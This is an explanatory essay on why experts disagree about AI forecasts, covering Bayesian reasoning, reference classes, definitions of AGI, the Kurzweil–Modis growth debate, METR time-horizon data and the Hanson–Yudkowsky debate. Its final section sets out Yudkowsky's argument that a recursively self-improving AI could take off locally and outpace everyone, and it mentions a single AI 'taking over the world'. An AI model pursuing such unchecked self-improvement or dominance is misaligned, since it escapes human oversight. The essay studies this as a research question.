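# Why experts keep disagreeing about the future of AI: historical comparisons, definitions, and ways to narrow the gap

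## Forecasts, reference cases and definitions: the basic ideas

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim about when machines will reach some level of ability, or about how they will then affect work, science and politics. Researchers have made such claims since the field began in the 1950s, and they have never agreed. Most of the current debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is, roughly, AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Researchers differ on how wide that range must be, what standard AI must meet and how to test it, which is one reason they disagree.

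In the spring of 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, director of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. That day the group had released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human researchers within about three years. Weeks later Patel spoke to Ege Erdil, who had worked at Epoch AI, an institute that gathers data on AI progress. Erdil thought AGI would take another three decades. He also took AI's potential seriously, and was helping to launch Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is to automate all work. The two men could use the same chatbots and read the same test results, but their forecasts were decades apart.

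More information would probably not have closed the gap. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a conversation recorded by Epoch AI, Erdil and his then colleague Matthew Barnett described different expectations, although they had shared an employer and its data. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the disagreement is mostly about the history of technology and only secondarily about the technology itself. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, from "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do so. In their account, the two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technologies usually follow. Knowing today's systems well does not settle these questions, because nobody has an AGI to examine. Fisher and Severini are interpreting what the parties wrote,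 so their method cannot show how many of Erdil's thirty years come from his reading of history. But their explanation does fit the way people argue about AI, which is largely by precedent.

A reference case is a past event or process that someone uses as a model for what AI will do. Fisher and Severini give an early example. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams took the rate at which coal extraction doubled, treated it as a law of technological progress, and later extended the law to thought. He concluded that progress would turn into "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. His coal figures may have been accurate, but whether they were much of a guide to thought is a separate question. The same question arises whenever someone cites electricity or human evolution in an argument about AI.

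### When a past case is evidence

Call the rival projections H1 and H2, a projection being a claim about how AI or its effects will develop that carries a date, a rate or a probability. Call the historical fact E. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then reads:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = (P(H1) / P(H2)) × (P(E | H1) / P(E | H2))

The left side is the odds between the projections after taking E into account. The right side is the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable E is under each projection. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change. So a past case, even one that is true, famous and similar to AI in some respect, bears on a dispute only if it is more probable on one side's view than on the other's.

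As an example with invented numbers, suppose Anna believes that AI will do most office work within ten years (H1), and Ben believes that it will take forty years or more (H2). To keep the sums easy, suppose also that these are the only options. Anna gives H1 a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, while Ben gives it 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Ben points out that factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor. Anna agrees, but says that owners had to rebuild the factories, which she would have expected to be slow whether or not AI turns out to be fast. She gives this fact a probability of 0.9 under both H1 and H2, and so does Ben, if he is candid. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the fact leaves Anna at 80% and Ben at 20%, however often Ben repeats it.

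Suppose he then finds a more relevant case, a kind of software that firms could install overnight but that still took thirty years to change how they worked. Anna grants that this had a probability of only 0.3 if her general picture is right, against 0.9 if Ben's is. Both therefore multiply their odds by 1/3. Anna's fall from 4:1 to 4:3, or about 57%, and Ben's fall from 1:4 to 1:12, or about 8%. Both have moved in the same direction, but Anna's odds are still sixteen times Ben's. Even good historical evidence that both sides read the same way closes a wide gap slowly. It would take two more independent cases of equal strength to bring Anna to about 13% and Ben to just under 1%, at which point they more or less agree.

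Often they will read it differently. Ben may think that AI would spread in ten years only in a world where powerful technologies generally spread fast, so the electric motor's slow spread should have surprised Anna. They then agree about the motor but disagree about P(E | H1), and they can usefully discuss why Anna's view would have led her to expect factories to adopt the motor slowly. Hindsight makes this difficult, because almost anyone can explain afterwards why they would have predicted what happened, and there is no reliable way to recover the probability Anna would have given before she heard the story.

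Selection is another weakness. If Ben went through two hundred technologies looking for a slow one, he was nearly certain to find one whichever projection is right, so the ratio for "Ben found a slow technology" moves back towards 1. The obvious fix is to count all the cases instead of picking single ones.

### The outside view, and the trouble with classes

Taking the outside view means forecasting from how all similar past cases turned out, before considering the details of the present one. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gives the standard example. In 1976 Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to have a complete draft ready for the ministry of education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the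 team's curriculum expert to recall other teams that had started from nothing and say how they had fared from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% had given up, and he could think of none among the rest that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He couldn't name anything that set this team above the others, and its resources were, if anything, slightly below average.

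The team quietly stopped discussing the forecast, carried on, and finished some eight years later. The expert had known the statistics all along but, as *The outside view* points out, had not used them when he made his own first guess. Kahneman and Lovallo put this down to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the record of past ones.

In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the forecast's accuracy in this one case a fluke, and he did not think the eight years proved anything. He argued more generally that the outside view, with a properly chosen class of past cases, shows roughly where the answer lies. The forecaster starts from the figure for that class and then adjusts it. In Kahneman's example, someone guessing a woman's height should start with the average for women in her city, then raise the guess on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball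 team.

Much depends on choosing the reference class properly. A reference class is the set of past cases to which one assigns a new case in order to estimate a frequency or a typical course, and any event belongs to many such sets. John Venn illustrated the difficulty in the nineteenth century. Suppose that nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, and that nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. Both statistics apply to John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, but they point in opposite directions. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science who held that probabilities are frequencies, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This helps only partly, because narrow classes contain few cases, and two equally narrow classes can still conflict. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan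 Hájek argued that some form of the problem affects every main account of what a probability is, not only frequency theories.

Statisticians manage this problem by making many predictions at once. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper, statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem across a large number of cases but cannot solve it for an individual one. AGI is an individual case, so forecasters still have to choose a reference class. To use invented rates, a forecaster who puts AGI in the class of "technologies that their own developers announced as close" might find that one in ten arrived within the decade, while another who puts it in the class of "engineering targets towards which progress was measurable every year" might find that half did. Both are taking the outside view, and each can accuse the other of treating AI as a special case. Kahneman's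 colleague had an easier task because his team clearly belonged to the class of teams writing new curricula, and he had seen enough of them to give a rate.

The phrase "outside view" has become confusing. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside view* notes that writers use it in several related senses, and in 2021 Kokotajlo proposed that people drop it and name the particular method they mean. Philosophers have developed a general version of this approach.

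### Barring the word

A verbal dispute is a disagreement that arises wholly or partly because the parties use a word in different senses. In William James's classic example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. A group of people agree on how the man and the squirrel moved but argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

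Most words are harder to split into separate senses than "going round", and people often cannot define terms they use competently. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers therefore recommends the method of elimination, which needs no definitions. The parties stop using the contested word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute had some substance, and they can continue with the new sentence, barring more words if necessary. If they cannot, the dispute was very probably verbal. Without the word "planet", people who disagree about Pluto may have nothing left to argue about, whereas people arguing over whether a defendant is a murderer can still ask what he did with the knife.

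Chalmers suggests a rough test for whether the new sentence is part of the original dispute. It passes if reasonable parties who came to agree on the new sentence, whichever way they settled it, would also agree on the original one. People who study AI disagreements use a similar idea called a crux, a question whose answer would change what a party believes about the main issue.

This example applies the method to AI dates, all of them invented. Three people have each given a best-guess year for three events and answered the question "When will we have AGI?"

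| Event | Carla | Dev | Emil |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the written exams of every profession | 2029 | 2029 | 2033 |
| AI does any remote desk job more cheaply than a person | 2036 | 2036 | 2044 |
| Machines do all work, nursing and plumbing included, more cheaply than people | 2058 | 2058 | 2063 |
| Answer to "When will we have AGI?" | 2029 | 2058 | 2063 |

Carla's and Dev's dates for AGI are 29 years apart, although they hold the same beliefs about every event in the table. Carla uses "AGI" for the exams and Dev uses it for the end of human work, so they would have nothing to disagree about if they stopped using the term. Carla's and Emil's dates are 34 years apart, and their dispute is partly verbal. Without the term, they would still differ by four years on the exams, eight on desk work and five on the rest, which is much less than their AGI dates suggest. Dev and Emil give similar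 dates for AGI, but they differ by as much on each event as Carla and Emil do.

Chalmers calls his shortcut for disputes of the form "What is X?" the subscript gambit. The parties replace the disputed word with numbered terms, here AGI₁ for the exams and AGI₂ for the end of human work, and ask what they still disagree about. Carla and Dev might differ over whether governments should prepare for AGI₁ or wait for AGI₂, which would be a real disagreement that the single word "AGI" had hidden.

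Forecasters can also appear to agree when they are predicting different things. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. It also reports that in January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. A system could fit one description but not the other, so the matching intervals are weak evidence that the two men expect the same thing.

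A dispute about AGI can be about more than semantics. Whether it is verbal depends on who is having it and what they already agree about, so two people may disagree only about what a word means while another two, arguing over the same sentence, disagree about the facts. The method of barring the disputed word is a heuristic, and Chalmers allows an exception for concepts so basic that the issue can't be stated without the word. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, a later paper, adds that anyone who accuses careful people of arguing over nothing takes on a heavy burden of proof. Sometimes the word also matters in itself. If a contract or a law takes effect when "AGI" arrives, somebody has to decide which sense of the term applies.

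### Definitions that observations can settle

An operational definition specifies which observations determine whether a term applies. In 1950 Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game that tests whether a questioner, exchanging typed messages, can tell the machine from a person. Hassabis has proposed a similar test, called the Einstein Test, of whether a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 can derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915.

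Such definitions are less precise than they seem. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Different choices can change whether a given system qualifies, and can move a forecast by decades. The expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites give a median of 2047 for machines that outperform workers at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The Einstein Test leaves open how many attempts the system gets and whether the examiners may steer it towards gravity. It might also fail because too little writing survives from before 1911 to train a capable system.

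Forecasting questions and bets need resolution criteria as well as definitions. These are the written rules by which someone will judge whether the question came true. "Will AGI arrive before 2035?" has none. A usable replacement might ask whether, by 31 December 2034, a single AI system will earn a pass from a named panel on at least 90 of 100 tasks drawn from remote jobs, with the same brief and software as a human professional and at a lower cost. This version has a deadline, a threshold and a judge, but it is no longer quite the question people cared about. A system might pass and change very little, or fail on eleven obscure tasks and still transform the economy. Tighter wording makes a question easier to judge but usually moves it further from the original question, and forecasters have to choose how much of that difference to accept. Agreed rules also won't make the word "intelligence"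 less disputed if it is what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, one that competent users never stop arguing over.

### Why experience corrects so little

In many fields, people find out when their methods are bad. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain learns the outcome the next day and has hundreds more outcomes within a year, enough to check whether it rains on about 30% of such days. Someone who predicts that AGI is three decades away may retire before learning whether the forecast was right.

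The answer will also come only once, and one outcome is weak evidence of who reasoned well. Suppose that AGI, under some agreed rule, arrives by 2035, and that one expert had given this a probability of 80% and another 20%. By the arithmetic used for Anna and Ben, the outcome favours the first expert by a factor of four. Two heads in a row favour a two-headed coin over a fair one by the same factor, and few people would conclude from two tosses that a coin had two heads.

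Many forecasts will never be scored. Some lack resolution criteria, so people can still disagree about whether the predicted event happened once its date arrives. Others depend on a condition, such as governments not intervening in the industry, and cannot be scored if the condition is not met. If a forecast that AI will kill everyone came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. Forecasters can write and score narrower questions that resolve sooner, but then someone has to show that people who forecast these well also forecast long-range questions well. That evidence is slow to collect because it also requires scoring long-range forecasts.

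## Kurzweil and Modis on whether technological growth levels off

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, and Theodore Modis, a physicist who founded a forecasting firm, have disagreed since 2005 about whether technological progress will keep accelerating or level off. Both started from some of the same data, and Kurzweil built the argument of his book *The Singularity Is Near* on a graph of milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, that Modis had collected. Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean change so rapid that it breaks with all earlier human history, and he expects it in the mid-2040s. A few of the forecasts made in the dispute can now be checked.

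### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technology grows exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. In his simplest model, V is the computing power that a dollar buys and W is the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Power depends on knowledge, and better computers help people add to that knowledge:

V = c₁W

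dW/dt = c₂V = c₁c₂W

W and V both grow exponentially because each grows in proportion to its own size. Kurzweil then adds that as computing becomes better value, people spend more on improving it, which raises the growth rate itself.

Kurzweil doesn't think any single technology can sustain exponential growth. In his view, each method follows an S-curve: slow growth, then rapid growth, then a plateau as engineers exhaust what the method can do. They then switch to another, and the S-curves join into one long exponential. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines, from electromechanical calculators to computers built with relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors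 on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

The obvious objection is that growth runs out of resources, as it does when rabbits reach a new continent and multiply until they lack food and space. Kurzweil replied that technology draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources, the tools that each stage supplies to the next and human ingenuity in ever-changing markets. Matter and energy limit how much computing is possible, but he thought nobody would come near those limits this century.

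Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the rabbits. In his account, anything that grows under competition grows in proportion both to what it has already achieved and to what remains. If K is the ceiling and r the initial growth rate, then:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

Apart from the bracket, this is Kurzweil's equation, and the bracket is close to 1 as long as x is small. Modis also accepts that S-curves follow one another. Italian railways, for example, spread in three waves. But he holds that the waves together trace a larger S-curve, which also flattens. Kurzweil grants that the long exponential must end some day, and Fisher and Severini report his view that he and Modis only disagree about how long that will take. So the two men agree that each wave is an S-curve and that overall growth has a ceiling, but they dispute how high that ceiling is.

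### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

The solution of Modis's equation is the logistic curve, where t₀ is the time at which growth is halfway to the ceiling:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, so x is almost exactly the exponential Ke^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing that exponential by the logistic gives 1 + e^(r(t − t₀)). If p = x/K is the share of the ceiling already reached, then e^(r(t − t₀)) equals p/(1 − p), and the ratio simplifies to 1/(1 − p).

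| Share of ceiling reached (p) | Excess of exponential over logistic | Percentage growth rate, compared with the start | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99% | 100-fold |
| 10% | 11% | 90% | 10-fold |
| 13% | 15% | 87% | nearly 8-fold |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 2-fold |

When x is at 1% of its ceiling, someone would have to measure it to within about 1% to tell logistic growth from exponential growth, and few people can measure a technology that well. For example, Modis found that an exponential fits cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic does. The curves separated only after that, at roughly 20% of the eventual ceiling, so an analyst in 1951 could not have worked out the ceiling from the 92 years of data available.

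A long run of exponential growth in computing therefore does little to decide between Kurzweil and Modis, because it is about as probable on one view as on the other. Modis reports that a logistic fits US economic output about three times better than an exponential, by a standard statistical measure of misfit, but this may not help much either. An exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling, and the logistic has an extra parameter to adjust, so the best logistic can never fit worse.

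Modis tried to locate the ceiling another way. He argued that a growth process cannot seriously affect society until it has reached about a tenth of its final size. In three cases (US oil, transistors and world population), he estimated that the serious impact began at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. If computing is only now starting to transform society, as Kurzweil believes, it can grow at most another fourteenfold.

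This argument is circular because finding the ceiling requires already knowing it. Modis fitted world population twice and got very different ceilings because he used different periods of history. With data from 1900 to 2009, he got a curve that was already flattening, on which the population explosion of the nineteenth century began at 8% of the limit. With data from the time of Christ to 2000, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in the year 2700, give or take up to 75%. Today's eight billion people are only about 0.5% of that second ceiling, yet they have already affected the planet considerably. Modis calls the date far-fetched, but he also cites a calculation that the Earth could support about a trillion people.

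### Forecasts that have come due

In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the number of internet users and concluded that the rush was over. He wrote that use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put the figure at about 92% in early 2025, and still rising, so his ceiling was at least twenty points too low. This should have been an easy case for an S-curve, because the share of Americans online has a maximum and growth was well past halfway, where an S-curve is easy to tell apart from an exponential.

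He had expected about a decade of slow growth and then perhaps a new S-curve. That possibility saves the theory from refutation, but if a new wave can always begin, the theory is consistent with both a pause at 72% and a climb to 92%, so neither is evidence for it.

Modis has also been right. Using data up to 1988, he forecast that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all US deaths in the late 1990s, while other forecasts at the time ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. Figures for the next ten years followed his curve. One hit and one miss are too few to establish his success rate. Modis has said that he has probably fitted more logistic curves than anyone in history, and somebody would have to score all of them, not just the ones that he or his critics remember.

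Modis used the milestones to compare the two curves directly. He merged 302 events from various timelines into 28 clusters and assumed that each cluster was equally important. The logistic curve predicted the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. The exponential curve predicted them in 2009 and 2015, with later milestones ever closer together and infinite change shortly after 2022. By 2012 Modis could see no candidate for the 2009 milestone, and he took this as evidence for the logistic curve. The predicted infinite change has not happened either.

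This weakens the case for that particular exponential, but Modis admitted that its date could be wrong by more than twenty years, a margin that would include Kurzweil's 2040s. He also listed faults in the data, including one timeline that consisted of his own guesses, and wondered whether the acceleration was an illusion, because people remember recent events better than remote ones. Someone has to decide what counts as a milestone, and anyone who counts the chatbots of the early 2020s has one that neither curve predicted.

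Henry Adams's forecast of a "straight line to infinity" by 2025 has failed more plainly, and he also used data on coal to forecast thought. Kurzweil and Modis run a milder version of the same risk when they choose what to measure. Kurzweil measures computing speed per dollar, and finds that its doubling time gets shorter through the century. Modis looks at the number of transistors on a chip, and points out that Gordon Moore gave a doubling time of one year in 1965 but had lengthened it to two by 1975. Both series describe computers getting better, but growth speeds up in Kurzweil's and slows down in Modis's.

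### When research gets harder

Sceptics have stronger evidence than fitted curves. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors compared progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. Fisher and Severini summarise the finding as research productivity halving about every 13 years. The decline appears in computer chips, farming and cancer research, so it isn't limited to one industry.

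Research productivity here means the percentage growth that a given amount of research yields. If it halves every 13 years, a society that wants steady growth must double its research effort every 13 years, an increase of about 5.5% a year, or about two-hundredfold over a century. Unlike a smooth exponential, this pattern bears on the dispute. In Kurzweil's model, more spending and better tools should together make percentage growth faster. On Bloom's figures, each unit of research effort achieved less even though researchers had better tools every decade. Someone who expects limits would predict this result, and Kurzweil would have to explain it.

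Kurzweil can explain this, because his model includes rising expenditure and nothing in Bloom's figures shows that research effort must stop growing. But human researchers are slow to train and limited in number, so a two-hundredfold increase looks hard to repeat. If AI systems could do research, effort might grow much faster than 5.5% a year and more than offset the decline in productivity. If they can do only the parts of research that were already easy, the remaining parts will slow overall progress. Past productivity figures can't be used to tell which will happen, because people did nearly all the research in the years they cover.

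### Does the disagreement escape evidence?

Fisher and Severini treat Kurzweil and Modis as examples of two camps, transformationalists and sceptics, and divide each by how certain its members are. Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, think transformative change is inevitable. Weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Weak sceptics, such as Modis, are willing to forecast but expect different curves. Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

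Fisher and Severini argue that everyone in the debate has to answer their three questions, openly or not, about non-biological intelligence, time frame and trajectory. For trajectory, they sketch three possible worlds, according to whether bottlenecks or innovations grow faster. In the stagnation world, bottlenecks multiply faster and each advance is harder than the one before. In the steady-state world, the two keep pace. In the singularity world, each innovation makes the next one easier, so progress accelerates. They hold that none of the answers is "liable to scientific proof".

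That is true of proof, but forecasters rarely have proof of anything. Fisher and Severini themselves cite evidence, using Bloom's figures against the singularity world and the 92% against Modis. Neither would matter if the trajectory of technology were purely a question of outlook. It's fairer to say that the evidence is weak where it is most needed, because data can show whether research is getting harder now but not whether there is a ceiling still a hundredfold away.

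Scoring old forecasts can also help show how far ahead people can predict, although few long-range forecasts are precise enough to score. The question about biology is partly about how to define "intelligence". If it means something that only evolution can produce, then machines lack it by definition, but they might still take over most office work. Without the word, the remaining questions are about what machines can do, and people can test those. Part of the philosophical issue remains, since a machine might do the work without understanding anything, but that is separate from whether it would transform the economy.

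Fisher and Severini also say that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of argument, because anyone who expects AGI soon must believe that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history will go on working roughly as it has, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This is a fair objection to the strong version of the view, which treats the outcome as inevitable and so requires certainty about every step. A forecaster who gave each of three independent steps an 80% chance would give all three together only a 51% chance.

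This argument is less convincing against the weak version, which doesn't require exponential growth. If machines need to reach some fixed level of ability, a logistic curve will get them there as long as its ceiling is above that level, and so will steady growth, only later. Modis also assumes that growth processes will keep following the curve they followed in the past. A sceptic who gives transformation by 2060 a 2% chance is making a bold claim about trajectory too. The burden of proof should depend on how confident a forecast is, whether it predicts transformation or not. Fisher and Severini come close to granting this when they say that the transformationalist case is not impossible, especially in its weaker form.

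### The same problem in current data

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, produces what is probably the most cited growth curve in the current debate. The curve shows the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which researchers expect a model to succeed half the time. They give the model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate each task's length by how long it would take a skilled person.

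METR (2026) published a revised table in January, in which Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic had released two months earlier, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The doubling time depends on where the series starts. Projecting each version forward for one year from 320 minutes gives:

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| All, from 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
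| From 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| From 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

The first row means about half a working week and the last more than two weeks. After a second year, the figures would be 70 hours and about 1,600 hours. Forecasters who think something changed in 2024 will prefer the short window, while those who think short windows mostly pick up noise will prefer the long one. The table is not enough to show who is right. The long series is also not fully consistent, because METR took its values for the three oldest models from an earlier set of tasks.

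None of these rows has a ceiling. METR says on its regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it has seen no slowdown and that fitting a logistic to the left side alone can give "wildly different asymptotes". Modis had the same difficulty with population. The measurements are also rough. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, about a factor of two each way, and an exponential doesn't exceed a logistic by a factor of two until the logistic has reached half its ceiling. A series of measurements would reveal a slowdown sooner than a single one, but probably not much before it was well under way.

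METR's measurements may not be reliable enough to show whether the 19-hour or the 93-hour projection was closer, though that should be easier than finding a ceiling. The year from Opus 4.5's release ended in November 2026, but both projections exceed 16 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above that length are unreliable with this set of tasks because too few of the tasks are long enough.

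Earlier results don't settle it either. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, after a correction METR made in March. Opus 4.5 is at about 4.9 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is at 12.0. Over three months, the slow trend would have raised 4.9 hours to about 6.7, and the fast trend to about 9.9. The measured 12.0 is closer to the fast trend, but its interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours includes both projections.

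The natural remedy is to use longer tasks, which METR has begun to add. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Both of the January trends are exponential, so that finding is consistent with both.

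New tasks can also shift the trend. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, partly because GPT-4's estimated horizon dropped and GPT-5's rose. A horizon measured on the longer tasks can be compared with a projection from 320 minutes only if METR has tested the older models on the same tasks.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The choice of starting year affects the doubling time far more than any of these adjustments, changing it by more than a factor of two.

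Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a reason to distrust the fast window in particular. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Models could therefore move quickly through that range without improving much, and several did so after the start of 2024. Above that range, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling about every 113 days, which falls between the fast and slow trends, but two such uncertain points are weak evidence.

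METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, the news site Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. If that is right, AI has begun to supply the extra effort that is needed according to Bloom's figures, at least at one company and on tasks that are easy to check. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also acknowledges that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger.

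In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own staff's work to reach the opposite conclusion. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. His comparison runs from June to October, a shorter window than any in METR's table.

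## Hanson and Yudkowsky on economic history and human evolution

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence could speed up progress enormously, but they disagreed about how widely the gains would spread. Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected one AI to improve itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up. People came to call this sudden, local takeoff "foom". Hanson expected a broad takeoff, with many firms and countries speeding up more or less together.

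They argued about it in late 2008 on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* contains both exchanges and a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky. Some of the important posts date from June 2008, before the main debate.

### Three growth modes

Hanson's reference case was the growth of the world economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) assembled 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, but people lived close to subsistence, so population roughly indicates output. Three exponentials fitted the series well, one each for hunting, farming and industry. For comparison, he added an older trend, the size of the largest animal brains.

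| What grew | Doubling time | Speed relative to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

Hanson assumed that the next jump would be about as large as one of these. Dividing 6.3 years by each ratio gives a new doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow more than sixty-million-fold in a year. The date of the jump was much less certain. If the industrial era lasted for as much growth as the hunting or farming era had, the next growth mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

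The doubling time is also less certain than it looks. A plain sum of four exponentials fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. But it put the current doubling time at 15 years and the next one anywhere from a few weeks to four years. Hanson used the 15-year figure in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he described industry as growing about 60 times as fast as farming. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to three months.

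Hanson preferred the three-mode version, although it did worse in his own test. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, while the sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The three-mode version also puts the midpoint of the shift to industry in 2020, and its formula implies that output should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years by then. At its recent growth rate of roughly 3% a year, the world economy takes more than 20 years to double. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson (2000) claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

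There may not even be separate modes. Contributors to a later discussion, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, debated a smoother model in which the growth rate g depends on output y:

g = s × y^B

Growth is exponential if B is 0, but if B is above 0, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, and output reaches infinity at a finite date unless something stops it. One contributor, who had fitted this model himself, put B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC. On that reading, farming and industry are parts of a single accelerating curve, so there is no typical jump to extrapolate. But all of these models describe total world output, which would soar in either a local or a broad takeoff.

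### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Hanson used another pattern in the same history to address who would benefit. In *Outside View of Singularity*, from June 2008, he argued that with each new growth mode, the first people to adopt it had gained a smaller advantage over everyone else, and he gave three reasons.

Assuming 25-year generations, the hunting economy took about 9,000 generations to double, the farming economy took 36, and today's economy takes less than one. If rivals catch up after some fixed fraction of a doubling time, the leaders now have fewer generations in which to outbreed them.

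Information also spreads more easily than it used to. Species that cannot learn from one another can spread an innovation only by displacing their competitors, but farmers can copy their neighbours. Trading partners depend on each other, so they tend to prosper together. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a good deal relative to other regions. From these trends Hanson expected moderate inequality in the next transition, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

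He acknowledged that the argument about generations depends on how long a generation lasts. Software that could copy itself in an hour would fit 336 generations into a two-week doubling, which would reverse the trend. A commenter on the post objected to the argument about copying because a company can keep its code on a private server, whereas ploughs and factories are hard to hide. So the case for a broad takeoff depends heavily on how quickly knowledge leaks out of AI companies, and the history of farming is a poor guide to that.

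### A small change in brains

Yudkowsky started from human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and consists of much the same tissue, but only humans have reshaped the planet. He concluded that evolution had not run into steeply diminishing returns between chimpanzees and humans, and that a modest improvement in a mind's design can hugely increase its power.

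Yudkowsky thought that AI would add something without precedent. Natural selection had produced better brains without itself becoming more effective as a result, and although humans accumulated knowledge and tools, they couldn't redesign their own brains. An AI that was good at designing AI could improve its own design ability. In posts such as "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", which appear in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he argued that this loop would probably either stall or accelerate rapidly, because steady growth requires returns in a narrow range.

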